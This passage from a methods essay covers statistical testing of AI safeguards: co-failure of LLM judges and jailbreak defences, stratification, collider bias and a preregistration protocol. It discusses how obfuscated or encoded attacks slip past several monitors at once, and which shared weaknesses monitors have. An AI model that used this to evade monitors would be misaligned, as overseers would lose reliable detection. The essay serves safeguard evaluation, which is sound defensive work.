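| External | 69 | 18 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All | 281 | 279 | 59 | 27.7 |

The older version answered most of the external actions, which this judge almost never missed. This easier mix hid part of the gap between the versions in an unstratified test, which gives $p = 0.18$. In a test stratified by collection, the older version's 35 misses exceed the expected number by 7.3, and the p-value falls to 0.053.

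Grouping by collection removes the bias only if the version that answered each batch was random within each collection. That is doubtful here, because the older version answered 12 of its 50 batches after the newer version had refused. If the newer version tended to refuse batches that were harder to judge, the older one received harder actions even within a collection.

Missing results raise the same problem. When Yang ran the safeguards on 598 risky code snippets from another team's benchmark, a platform filter blocked every response to four of one judge's batches, so 40 verdicts were missing. The filter probably reacted to the content. Yang kept only the 558 snippets that all three judges had assessed, which keeps the comparison fair but means it covers a slightly different population of snippets. If most inputs reached both safeguards, the evaluator should keep those inputs as pairs because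 pairing makes the comparison more precise.

### Whether two safeguards fail together

For co-failure, let X be whether an input breaches safeguard A and Y whether it breaches safeguard B. Each input now contributes only one observation, the pair of outcomes, so it can't be its own stratum. The evaluator has to group inputs of similar difficulty instead.

Suppose 100 strong inputs each breach A with probability 0.8 and, independently, B with probability 0.8. Suppose 100 weak inputs each breach A and B with probability 0.2, again independently. The expected counts are as follows.

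| | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 1 |
| All 200 | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 | 4.5 |

The correlation $\phi$ in the pooled table is 0.36, and a chi-squared test gives a p-value below one in a million. There is no association within either stratum. The expected number of joint breaches is $80 \times 80/100 = 64$ among strong inputs and $20 \times 20/100 = 4$ among weak ones. The total of 68 equals the observed count, and the common odds ratio is 1.

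Eckhardt and Lee's model of coincident software failures predicts the size of the pooled association. Here the failure probability $\theta$ is 0.8 or 0.2, and its variance of 0.09 adds 18 joint breaches to the 50 expected under independence. Dividing by the variance of a yes/no outcome with mean $p$ gives

$$\phi = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.36.$$

In this model, $\phi$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because the parameters needed to predict how much worse a real system will be are hard to estimate. The stratified test requires only a way to tell which inputs are similar, not estimates of those parameters.

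Developers often choose safeguards that work differently from one another, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that programs are picked at random. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by diverse methods and showed that this diversity makes joint failure less likely. In the example, suppose B works differently and fails on 60% of the strong inputs and 40% of the weak ones. B still fails on half of all inputs, but only 56 inputs now breach both safeguards, and $\phi$ falls from 0.36 to 0.12. Within each group the failures are independent, as before. If the only link between similar safeguards were that the same inputs are difficult for both, $\phi$ would therefore still be high for similar safeguards and low for dissimilar ones.

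Counting joint failures can show that failures are not independent, as it did in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, but it cannot show why. Knight and Leveson therefore also examined some of the individual faults. Researchers comparing two safeguards can similarly read the inputs that breached both.

The strata have to be narrow enough that the inputs in each one have similar breach probabilities. Suppose there are four kinds of input, 50 of each, with breach probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the evaluator sorts them only into "strong" and "weak". The strong group then has 65 joint breaches, 15 of A only, 15 of B only and 5 of neither, for an odds ratio of 1.4. The weak group has the same odds ratio. Stratifying has reduced the odds ratio from 5.4 in the pooled data to 1.4, but an evaluator might attribute the remaining association to a shared flaw when none exists. Mantel and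 Haenszel describe the same effect with age. For some cancers, patients in a broad age band are older on average than other people in that band, so the band only partly controls for age.

### What $\phi$ can and cannot reach

With the counts of a single table,

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when breaches count as 1 and the rest as 0. Two safeguards can have $\phi = 1$ only if they have equal breach rates. If the rates are $p_1 \le p_2$, the largest possible value is

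$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}},$$

which occurs when every input that breaches the stronger safeguard also breaches the weaker one.

The ceiling on $\phi$ can make a strong association look weak. In Yang's data, GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 560 actions, and the Opus judge missed 59, including 6 of those 8. Even so, $\phi$ is only 0.25, because its ceiling for this pair is 0.35. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus each missed 59 actions and shared 29 of them, with $\phi = 0.43$ and a ceiling of 1. Haiku and Opus are therefore the more closely associated pair by $\phi$, but GPT-5.5 and Opus have the higher odds ratio, 28 compared with 15. Both are valid measures of different things, and a report that gives only one can mislead.

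Yang had planned to treat two safeguards as independent if $\phi$ was reliably between −0.30 and 0.30, and to check this rule on judges known to fail together. The rule counted GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as independent despite an odds ratio of 8.6, so Yang rejected it. This happened because GPT-5.5 had 8 misses and Sonnet had 95, so $\phi$ could not have exceeded 0.27 even if Sonnet had missed everything GPT-5.5 missed.

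The coefficient $\phi$ also has a lower limit, which is close to zero when failures are rare. If two safeguards each fail on 10% of inputs and never on the same one, $\phi$ is only −0.11. A value near zero therefore does little to distinguish safeguards that fail independently from safeguards that never fail together. Yang reports both $\phi$ and $\phi/\phi_{\max}$, but the ratio corrects only for the upper limit. Reporting the four counts avoids both problems and lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

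### When the groups disagree

The common odds ratio can also be 1 when there are strong associations within groups. For example, two safeguards might both be bad at vaguely worded requests, while each can decode encoded requests that the other cannot.

| | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague requests | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Encoded requests | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.06 |
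| All 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The expected number of joint breaches is 25 in each stratum, so the excess of 15 in one cancels the shortfall of 15 in the other. Both the pooled odds ratio and the common odds ratio are exactly 1. A developer who concluded that the safeguards fail independently would expect 25% of vague requests to get past both, but 40% do.

The Breslow–Day test looks for this kind of disagreement. For each stratum, it finds the count $\hat a_i$ that would give the stratum the common odds ratio while keeping its row and column totals. It then compares that count with the observed one:

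$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\hat V_i}, \qquad \frac{1}{\hat V_i} = \frac{1}{\hat a_i} + \frac{1}{\hat b_i} + \frac{1}{\hat c_i} + \frac{1}{\hat d_i},$$

where $\hat b_i$, $\hat c_i$ and $\hat d_i$ complete the table. With $I$ strata and equal odds ratios, $X^2$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $I-1$ degrees of freedom. In the example, each $\hat a_i$ is 25 and each $\hat V_i$ is 6.25, so $X^2 = 36 + 36 = 72$, and chance is not a credible explanation.

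Breslow and Day warn that the approximation may fail when there are many strata with few observations in each. The test can also miss a steady trend, because it doesn't use the order of the strata. A test for trend with one degree of freedom is more likely to detect a gradual increase in the association from the easiest inputs to the hardest.

Statisticians disagree about what to do with a common odds ratio when the odds ratio varies between strata. Mantel and Haenszel thought the assumption of a constant ratio was usually untenable, but still offered their estimate as a reasonable average. Breslow and Day consider the average of little interest when the data are inconsistent with a constant ratio, and prefer to describe how the ratio varies. Describing the variation seems better for safeguards, at least when the direction of the association changes between strata, because a developer can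 act on knowing that two safeguards share a weakness to one type of attack. If the odds ratios were 3 and 6, which are in the same direction, the average would do little harm.

### Yang's results within each collection

Yang used the CMH test to check whether pooling the three collections had created the associations between safeguards. If one collection were harder than the others for every safeguard, pooling would produce joint misses, as in the 68/32/32/68 table. The p-values below are for the stratified odds ratios.

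| Pair | Pooled odds ratio | Stratified by collection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus + Sonnet | 48.5 | 43.4 | $9 \times 10^{-38}$ |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 23.2 | 21.2 | $8 \times 10^{-29}$ |
| Haiku + Opus | 15.2 | 12.8 | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 28.3 | 26.7 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 28.3 | 25.5 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 8.6 | 7.5 | 0.005 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
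| Rules + Haiku | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Rules + Opus | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.30 |

Stratifying hardly changes the odds ratios for pairs of judges, so differences between the collections account for little of the association between judges. The p-values for GPT-5.5 are imprecise because it missed only 8 actions. For GPT-5.5 and Opus, the expected number of joint misses is 0.9, well below the recommended minimum of 5. An exact calculation still gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the original p-value of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ suggests.

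More surprisingly, all four odds ratios for the rule layer rise when the analysis separates the collections, although Yang emphasises that the layer's pooled correlations with the judges are close to zero. The counts for the rules and Opus, which can be calculated from Yang's published figures, show why.

| Collection | Both miss | Only rules miss | Only Opus misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
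| Internal | 0 | 8 | 11 | 110 |
| Independent | 6 | 15 | 41 | 282 |
| External | 1 | 45 | 0 | 41 |
| All | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 |

The rules missed 46 of the 87 external actions, a domain they were not written for, while Opus missed one. Because the external collection was hard for the rules and easy for Opus, pooling the collections made their misses look slightly complementary, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Within the collections, 7 joint misses were observed against 4.1 expected, and the common odds ratio is 2.18. So part of the apparent independence comes from the mix of collections.

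The data don't establish whether the rules and the judges tend to fail together or fail independently. None of the four stratified associations is statistically significant, and they aren't separate pieces of evidence because all four use the same rule verdicts. Yang had decided in advance to accept independence if an odds ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2, but no pair met that criterion, even without stratifying. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.3 to 10. The pooled figures still fairly describe how many actions got past both safeguards in this mix of actions. A developer whose agents mostly perform one kind of action should give more weight to the figures for that kind, even though they rest on little data.

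The Breslow–Day test found significant disagreement between collections for only one of the ten pairs, GPT-5.5 and Opus ($p = 0.026$). Yang notes that different versions of Opus had answered in different collections and concludes that a single odds ratio is not an acceptable summary for this pair. But the disagreement itself is doubtful, because two actions contribute about 7.2 of the test statistic of 7.3: an internal one that GPT-5.5 missed and Opus caught, and an external one that both missed. The test is unreliable with such sparse data, and one p-value below 0.05 among ten tests would be unremarkable anyway. Sparse data also make the nonsignificant results for the rule layer and for GPT-5.5's other pairs weak evidence that their odds ratios are constant.

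Stratifying by collection rules out differences in difficulty between collections as the explanation for the judges' shared misses. Differences between actions within a collection could still explain them. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions and missed 29 together. Suppose 120 of the actions were hard to judge, each judge independently missed a hard action with probability 0.49, and neither missed any of the others. Each judge would then miss about 59 actions, and they would miss about 29 together, as observed. If every collection contained the same share of these hard actions, stratifying by collection would leave the odds ratio at about 15. To test this explanation, the evaluator needs a measure of each action's difficulty.

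## When stratifying creates bias

One way to measure an input's difficulty is to count how many other safeguards it breaches. This count is an outside stratifier because it comes from systems that are not in the comparison. Alotaibi and colleagues used one in the earlier version of the jailbreak study. For each pair of safeguards, they sorted the 100 harmful requests into about six groups by how many of the remaining safeguards failed on each one. They then calculated the pair's common odds ratio within the groups. The table shows five of the fifteen pairs.

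| Pair | Odds ratio, all requests | Common odds ratio within groups | p-value within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe + early-layer probe | 68 | 159 | below 0.001 |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt + perturbation aggregator | 12.3 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Improbable-text filter + early-layer probe | 19.1 | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| Improbable-text filter + odd-token statistic | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| Early-layer probe + perturbation aggregator | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

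These ratios all fall considerably, except the one for the two probes. That would happen if the safeguards failed together only because some requests are easy for the attacker, whichever safeguard is in place. But a ratio can also fall because the grouping hides a real link between two safeguards or creates a false one.

The score leaves out the two safeguards under test, which prevents the crudest mistake, grouping inputs by the outcomes under comparison. The score still can't be independent of those outcomes, because a score unrelated to the pair's failures would be useless as a measure of difficulty. Alotaibi and colleagues, however, write that leaving the pair out keeps the score independent of it, and Yang, who built a similar score for agent actions, writes that that score carries no information about the pair's joint outcome. Whether the grouping helps depends on why the outside safeguards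 fail on the same inputs as the pair.

Economists and statisticians call a variable a "bad control" if adjusting for it creates bias. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl describe the problem as an unintended gap between a regression coefficient and the effect it should represent, and stratifying on a bad control can produce the same gap.

### Groups that carry no information

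Overmatching means matching or stratifying on a variable that should not be controlled for. Its mildest form reduces precision without introducing bias. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, call this "unnecessary adjustment". They use "overadjustment bias" only for controlling for a variable on the path from cause to effect, or for a proxy that such a variable causes.

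Suppose two red teams write equally strong attacks, 100 each. One team sends 90 to safeguard A and 10 to B, and the other does the reverse.

    red team  →  safeguard the attack meets  →  breach

Grouping by team removes no bias, because the team affects breaches only through the choice of safeguard. It also discards information. Each group has a Mantel-Haenszel weight of $90 \times 10/100 = 9$, for a total of 18, compared with 50 for the ungrouped data. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore about 2.8 times as large. In medicine, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, note that researchers routinely match to improve precision, but this kind of matching reduces it.

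Stratifying can remove nearly all the information about whether two safeguards fail together. Suppose safeguards A and B are so similar that they disagree on only 6 of 100 requests, and the evaluator groups the requests by how many other safeguards failed.

| Other safeguards that failed | Both A and B fail | Only A | Only B | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 0 |
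| Many | 66 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 requests | 66 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 205 |

The odds ratio falls from 205 to 0, even though the two safeguards fail together on 66 requests. A common odds ratio of 0 would normally mean that they never fail together on inputs of similar difficulty. Here it is 0 because the numerator of the Mantel–Haenszel formula multiplies each group's joint failures by its joint successes, and at least one of those counts is zero in every group. If A and B had agreed on every request, the denominator would also be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

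The p-value is no better. In the second group, A stopped 2 of 70 requests and B stopped 2 others, as independent safeguards usually would. But 2 requests each are far too few to show whether A and B tend to stop the same ones. With the row and column totals fixed, the number of joint failures had to be between 66 and 68, and the expected number is 66.1. As a rule of thumb, the expected number should be at least 5 away from both limits.

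This happened to the two probes when Alotaibi and colleagues set the probes' thresholds on 805 other instructions. Neither probe failed in the groups where few other safeguards had failed, and both failed in the groups where many had. The association over all requests was still positive and significant, but no group contained both joint failures and joint successes. The researchers rightly treat the stratified result as undefined, not as evidence that the probes fail independently.

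The ratio of 159 under the original thresholds is also fragile. The middle-layer probe failed on 68 requests, the early-layer probe on 60, and both on 58, so only the middle-layer probe failed on ten requests and only the early-layer probe failed on two. The formula's denominator multiplies these two counts within each group, so the ratio would be infinite if neither of the two requests shared a group with any of the ten. The ratio's rise from 68 to 159 is therefore weak evidence that grouping by difficulty strengthened the association.

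The guard model's result was even more extreme. It failed on only one request, and every other safeguard also failed on that request, so the common odds ratio was infinite for all six pairs that included the guard model.

The warning sign is a group in which one of the two safeguards always fails or always holds. Such a group adds nothing to the test, however many inputs it contains. If most inputs are in these groups, the evaluator can merge neighbouring groups, though this mixes inputs of different difficulty, or collect more inputs of moderate difficulty. Even without saturation, 100 requests give limited precision. Alotaibi and colleagues had about fifteen per group and report wide intervals for ten of the fifteen pairs, so they warn against reading a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect.

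### Comparing only the attacks that reach the model

Grouping by a mediator, a variable through which a safeguard has its effect, does more damage than a loss of precision. An input filter works by stopping attacks before the target model sees them:

    filter  →  attack reaches the model  →  breach

Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 100 attacks, and 80% of the attacks that reach the model succeed.

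| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that reach the model | 100 | 50 |
| Breaches | 80 | 40 |
| Breaches per attack sent | 80% | 40% |
| Breaches per attack that reaches the model | 80% | 80% |

The filter halves the ASR, but the last row shows no effect, because it includes only attacks that the filter did not stop. This error is easy to make with production data. A target model's logs contain only the requests that reached it, so a team that uses them to compare the rate of harmful replies before and after installing a filter is making the same comparison as the last row.

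*Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* describes this as a common mistake in medical research that usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The bias can also run in the other direction, and Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) reconsider its direction in *Not always towards the null*. Suppose 50 of the attacks are fluent and succeed 90% of the time when they reach the model, while the other 50 are garbled and succeed 70% of the time. Without a filter there are 80 breaches, as before. A filter that blocks all the garbled attacks reduces this to 45, but the success rate among attacks that reach the model rises from 80% to 90%, so the filter appears to make the model easier to attack.

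    filter  →  attack reaches the model  ←  wording of the attack  →  breach

Whether an attack reaches the model is now both a mediator and a collider, since the filter and the attack's wording both affect it. Every attack that reaches the model is fluent when the filter is on, but only half are when it is off. The comparison therefore mixes the filter's effect with the effect of wording, even though both arms started with identical attacks.

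Medical trials have the same problem when patients drop out. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a study of HIV treatment in which some patients leave because of the treatment's side effects and others because they are severely ill. Treated patients who stay despite the side effects tend to be less ill, so the treatment looks protective among those who remain, even if it doesn't work. Randomising the treatment doesn't prevent this, because patients leave after randomisation. Similarly, sending the same inputs to every safeguard doesn't prevent bias if the analysis later drops inputs because of what a safeguard did with them.

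An evaluator can spot a mediator by considering whether the variable would have had a different value for the same input under another safeguard. Reply length, the number of turns and whether the target refused could all have changed, but the language and topic of a fixed prompt could not. When the attacker adapts to each safeguard, even the wording of the final prompt depends on the safeguard. For example, a filter for improbable text forces attackers to write fluently, so grouping adaptive attacks by fluency would hide part of what the filter achieves this way.

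### A flaw that every safeguard shares

In a study of co-failure, the effect that grouping may hide is a flaw common to both safeguards. An outside stratifier hides it if the outside safeguards have the same flaw:

    A breached  ←  common flaw  →  B breached
                        ↓
           outside safeguards breached

Plain difficulty has the same diagram. In the earlier example, 100 strong inputs breached each safeguard with probability 0.8 and 100 weak ones with probability 0.2, which gave a pooled odds ratio of 4.5 for any two safeguards and 1 within each group. Now suppose the inputs are equally strong, but 100 of them phrase the request in an unusual way that every safeguard handles badly because the developers all trained on the same public examples. If each safeguard independently lets through 80% of these inputs and 20% of the others, every expected count stays the same, including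 the counts for three or more safeguards, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the breach records alone.

The choice of outside safeguards can determine the result even when the behavior of A and B stays the same. Suppose A and B both have this flaw. If many outside safeguards are used and all of them share it, the number that an input breaches separates the unusual requests from the others almost perfectly, and the common odds ratio for A and B is close to 1. If none of the outside safeguards has the flaw and each lets through half of both kinds of input, every group is an even mixture of the two kinds, and the ratio stays at 4.5.

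Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their test "under-credits genuine mechanism overlap" because it removes variation that arguably belongs to the effect they were looking for. In the terms of Schisterman, Cole and Platt, the number of outside failures is a proxy produced by the variable through which a common design leads to joint failure.

A regression with a term for each request does not avoid the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a mixed model in the later version, and its request term captures anything that makes a request more or less likely to breach all the safeguards. If two safeguards shared nothing else, the model predicts an average correlation of 0.487 between their failures on Vicuna-7B, excluding pairs with the guard model. The observed average was 0.585, so the request term accounts for 83% of the correlation. The researchers call what this term captures difficulty,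 but it would also include a flaw in all seven safeguards.

They also give a reason to expect such a flaw. All seven safeguards surround the same target model, and how safe that model's reply is depends heavily on the reply's first few words. An input that shifts those words could weaken several safeguards at once. After adjusting for how often each request breached the undefended model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the correlation disappeared and concluded that their data do not support this explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because an input that shifts the target's first words would also breach the undefended model more often. The adjustment would therefore remove the effect of this flaw along with that of difficulty. Their more cautious statement, that the experiment cannot attribute the shared failures to particular pairs of mechanisms, is easier to defend.

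The amount that researchers attribute to difficulty also depends on which outside safeguards they choose. Yang estimated how much of the excess in joint misses between pairs of judges came from difficulty:

| Outside safeguards used to measure difficulty | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

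Adding the rule layer lowers the estimates because its misses are a poor guide to which actions are difficult for judges, which makes the score noisier. Yang withdrew an earlier claim that the share was at least about 47%, and concludes that the data can't determine it. The remaining association is not evidence of a shared mechanism either. On the 558 risky code snippets from another team's benchmark, the rule layer and an Opus judge still had a significant association after Yang grouped the snippets by difficulty. The rule layer matches text patterns and the judge is a language model, so leftover differences in difficulty seem a more likely cause than a common flaw.

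Alotaibi and colleagues predicted that safeguards of the same kind would fail together. The two probes at first seemed to support a mechanism for this, but which pairs were significantly associated within groups changed with the grading and the thresholds.

| Grading and thresholds | Common odds ratio for the two probes | Pairs with a significant association within groups |
|---|---|---|
| One grading, original thresholds | 159 | The two probes |
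| Majority of five gradings, original thresholds | 11.8 | The two probes, and two pairs of different kinds |
| Thresholds from 805 other instructions | Undefined | Improbable-text filter + early-layer probe |

They dropped the claim about mechanism and say the question can't be settled with these data. A better test would change the suspected flaw directly. For example, if A and B both miss encoded requests, the evaluator could decode the requests before passing them to either safeguard, then check whether the joint failures disappear while other inputs of similar difficulty still get past both.

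### An outside safeguard with both weaknesses

Grouping can also create an association between the failures of safeguards that share no weakness. Suppose A can't read rare languages, B examines only one message at a time, and an outside safeguard C has both weaknesses. Of 400 attacks, 100 use a rare language, 100 split the request over several messages, 100 do both and 100 do neither. A safeguard fails exactly when an attack uses a trick it is weak to.

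    A breached  ←  rare language  →  C breached  ←  split request  →  B breached

| | Past both A and B | Past A only | Past B only | Past neither | Odds ratio | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C breached | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C not breached | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | undefined |
| All 400 attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Across all 400 attacks, breaches of A and B are independent. Among the 300 that breach C, A and B each seem more likely to stop an attack that the other misses. An attack that got past C must have used at least one of the tricks, so if A stopped it, it must have used a split request, which B always misses. Berkson's paradox about hospital patients arises in the same way.

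C's failure shares one cause with A's failure and another with B's, but it is not an effect of either failure. Hernán and colleagues also count this as selection bias, and note that one form of it is called M bias. Leaving A and B out of the difficulty score therefore does not prevent it.

The false association can look convincing. With these counts, we would expect 133 joint breaches among the attacks that got past C, but we observe 100. The CMH statistic is about 72, and the threshold for significance is 3.84. Testing more attacks would raise the statistic further. Hernán and colleagues point out that larger samples shrink associations due to chance but not those created by the structure of the data.

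The bias can arise even if the tricks don't always work. Suppose a rare language raises the probability of breaching A from 0.2 to 0.8, a split request does the same for B, and C still fails whenever an attack uses either trick. Among the attacks that breach C, the expected counts are then 96 that breach both A and B, 84 that breach only A, 84 that breach only B and 36 that breach neither. The odds ratio in this group is 0.49. Stratifying all 400 attacks by whether they breach C gives a common odds ratio of 0.54, with a p-value of about 0.01. Without stratifying, the odds ratio is still 1.

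In practice, an outside stratifier often both measures common difficulty and acts as a collider. If some attacks are strong against all three safeguards, grouping by C's failures removes part of the positive association that difficulty causes between the other two safeguards' failures, but it also adds a negative one. A ratio near 1 might then mean that difficulty explains the whole association, or that the negative association has cancelled a positive one caused by a flaw the two safeguards share.

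Grouping by a consequence of C's failure has a similar effect. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing heart disease. Restricting a study to people who take the drug links the causes of the disease, as does restricting it to people who have the disease. For safeguards, the equivalent could be a severity label that an analyst assigned after reading C's failure log. The label depends on which safeguards the attack had already beaten, though it may look like a property of the attack.

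An odds ratio that drops well below 1 after grouping is a warning sign, especially if the groups with many outside failures contain almost no inputs that both safeguards stopped. So is a result that changes when a different outside safeguard defines the groups. Neither proves there is a collider, because small samples can produce both. In the study by Alotaibi and colleagues, three of the fifteen pairs had common odds ratios of 1 or less, but two of those had p-values of 0.84 and 0.94, so chance alone could explain them.

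### Did grouping make obfuscated actions look harmless?

Yang's test of obfuscated actions may be a real case of this bias. Of the 560 actions that safeguards should have blocked, 65 hid a command by encoding it or expressing it indirectly. A broader category of 126 also included commands wrapped in code-execution functions and commands run remotely. Yang wanted to know whether such disguises made two judges miss the same action. For each of the six pairs of judges, he grouped the actions by how many of the other safeguards had missed them, and tested whether the pair jointly missed disguised actions more often than other actions within these groups.

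They had fewer, with a median common odds ratio of 0.00 for the 65 concealed actions and 0.17 for the broader category. Eleven of the twelve ratios were below 1, including the only two statistically significant ones.

A collider could in principle produce ratios like these:

    concealment  →  outside safeguards miss  ←  other difficulty  →  both judges miss

If concealment makes the outside safeguards miss more actions, the concealed actions will tend to be easier to catch in other ways than unconcealed actions missed by the same number of outside safeguards. The two judges under test would then miss fewer of the concealed actions, and the odds ratio would fall below 1 even if concealment had no effect on those judges. This is an inference from the test's design, and Yang does not suggest it.

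A collider is not needed to explain the result, because the odds ratios are below 1 before any grouping. Each pair of judges had between 0 and 3 joint misses among the 65 concealed actions. Among all 560 actions, counting "review" as a catch, Haiku and Opus had 29 joint misses, Haiku and Sonnet 43, and Opus and Sonnet 49. Even if each pair had the maximum of 3 among the concealed actions, the ungrouped odds ratios would be 0.87, 0.55 and 0.47, respectively.

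The median of 0.00 leads to the same conclusion. With six pairs, at least four of the ratios must have been practically zero, so those pairs almost certainly had no joint misses among the concealed actions. Their ratios are then zero with any choice of groups, or without groups. This is unsurprising for pairs with GPT-5.5, which had only 5 or 6 joint misses among all 560 actions. But only three pairs include GPT-5.5, so at least one pair of Claude judges must also have had no joint misses among the concealed actions. If concealment made no difference, the probability of having none would be about 3% for Haiku and Opus, and below 1% for each of the other two Claude pairs.

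The grouping may still have raised or lowered the nonzero ratios, but it is unclear which. Concealment probably helps an action get past the rule layer, which matches text, so including that layer in the difficulty score would lower the ratios. If the outside judges catch concealed actions more often than others, including the judges in the score would raise the ratios.

In Yang's data, concealed actions get past two judges at once less often than other actions, but with at most 3 joint misses per pair of judges, the test can rule out only fairly strong effects in the opposite direction. Yang concludes that the data aren't enough to tell whether the judges share a mechanism. It seems plausible that an encoded command looks suspicious to a language model. But nobody had optimised the disguises against these judges, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who tries many encodings and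 keeps one that works.

### Choosing by question

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | What to report | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a safeguard reduce breaches? | The difference over all attacks sent | Both arms received the same attacks |
| How many of these inputs get past both safeguards? | The unadjusted joint count | The test inputs resemble future ones |
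| How many would get past both with a different mix of inputs? | The joint rate in each group, weighted by the new mix | The rates within groups stay the same |
| Do the safeguards share a flaw of their own? | The association within groups of similar difficulty | The groups capture common difficulty without hiding the flaw or acting as a collider |

A developer who will face inputs like those in the test needs the unadjusted association between the safeguards' failures. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of Yang's dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The extra misses do the same damage whether they come from difficult actions or a shared flaw, and a developer who adjusted the association for difficulty would underestimate them.

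Grouping also helps predict the joint rate when the mix of inputs will change. In the example with strong and weak inputs, 64% of the strong inputs and 4% of the weak ones get past both safeguards. With equal numbers of each, the joint rate is 34%. If only a fifth of future inputs are strong, it becomes $0.2 \times 64\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 16\%$. Multiplying the two safeguards' overall rates, which would be 32% each, would give only 10%. This calculation does not depend on why the strong inputs are strong, so it works equally well if "strong" really means that the input exploits a flaw that both safeguards share.

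A claim that two safeguards share a flaw depends on why they fail. The evaluator has to argue that the difficulty measure is not a result of that flaw, and that the outside safeguards do not combine separate weaknesses of the two under test. Breach records can make these assumptions more or less plausible, for example by showing whether the result changes with the choice of outside safeguards, but they can't confirm them. Confirming them requires evidence about how the safeguards work or an experiment that removes the suspected flaw.

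## Planning, checking and reporting a comparison

After seeing the results, an evaluator who prefers safeguard B can usually find a reasonable-sounding threshold, grouping or scoring rule that favours B. The best protection is to choose all three and write them down before the first run.

### The protocol in order

1. State the estimand in one sentence and draw the diagram of what causes what. Say whether the question is which safeguard is breached less often or whether the two fail together.
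2. Run a small pilot on the undefended target, with both attacks and harmless prompts.
3. Choose the inputs, and any variable for grouping them, without looking at results from the safeguards under comparison. Calculate how many inputs the test needs, then freeze the list.
4. Write down the thresholds, the rule for scoring escalations and grader abstentions, the main test, and the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Register the plan publicly so that others can verify its date.
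5. Run every safeguard on every input, and include an undefended arm.
6. Put the runs in random order, use a fresh session for each, and log both the model version that answers and the exact text each safeguard receives.
7. Repeat the runs. If an attacker searches for prompts, give each search its own random numbers, and attack the undefended target at least three times.
8. Remove anything from the replies that reveals which safeguard was running, shuffle the arms together, and only then grade them.
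9. Compare the results with the repeated-run baseline and the undefended arm, as described below, before interpreting any pair of safeguards.
10. Report the counts, the planned analysis and every departure from the plan.

The pilot shows whether the target leaves room for a safeguard to make a measurable difference. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B left plenty of room, but Llama-2-7b-chat left little. Only 15% of attacks on it succeeded, and it refused half of the harmless prompts on its own. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attacks succeeded and the system refused all 100 harmless prompts, so the experiment could not show how the full stack's performance depends on the individual safeguards.

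Studies rarely follow a registered plan exactly, but the plan lets readers see what changed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a task into several steps or model calls. The study compares scaffolds rather than safeguards, but its crossed design raises the same problems. Gringras lists nine points on which the plan and the study differed at some stage. One is a configuration error that capped every reply at 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolded replies. Gringras also found that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) tested factual knowledge instead, so he kept them as a control and registered new sycophancy questions in an addendum. Heezcluded 2,000 answers after the logs showed that they came from the wrong version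 of Gemini.

The date of the plan matters too. Yang discloses registering tests of independence between safeguards after seeing the main results for an older set of verdicts. Yang could still set the limits for the tests before running them, but the results already seen could have influenced the choice of question.

### How many inputs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For McNemar's test, the required number of inputs depends on the gap in ASR, $\delta$, and on the share of inputs that breach exactly one of the safeguards, $\psi$:

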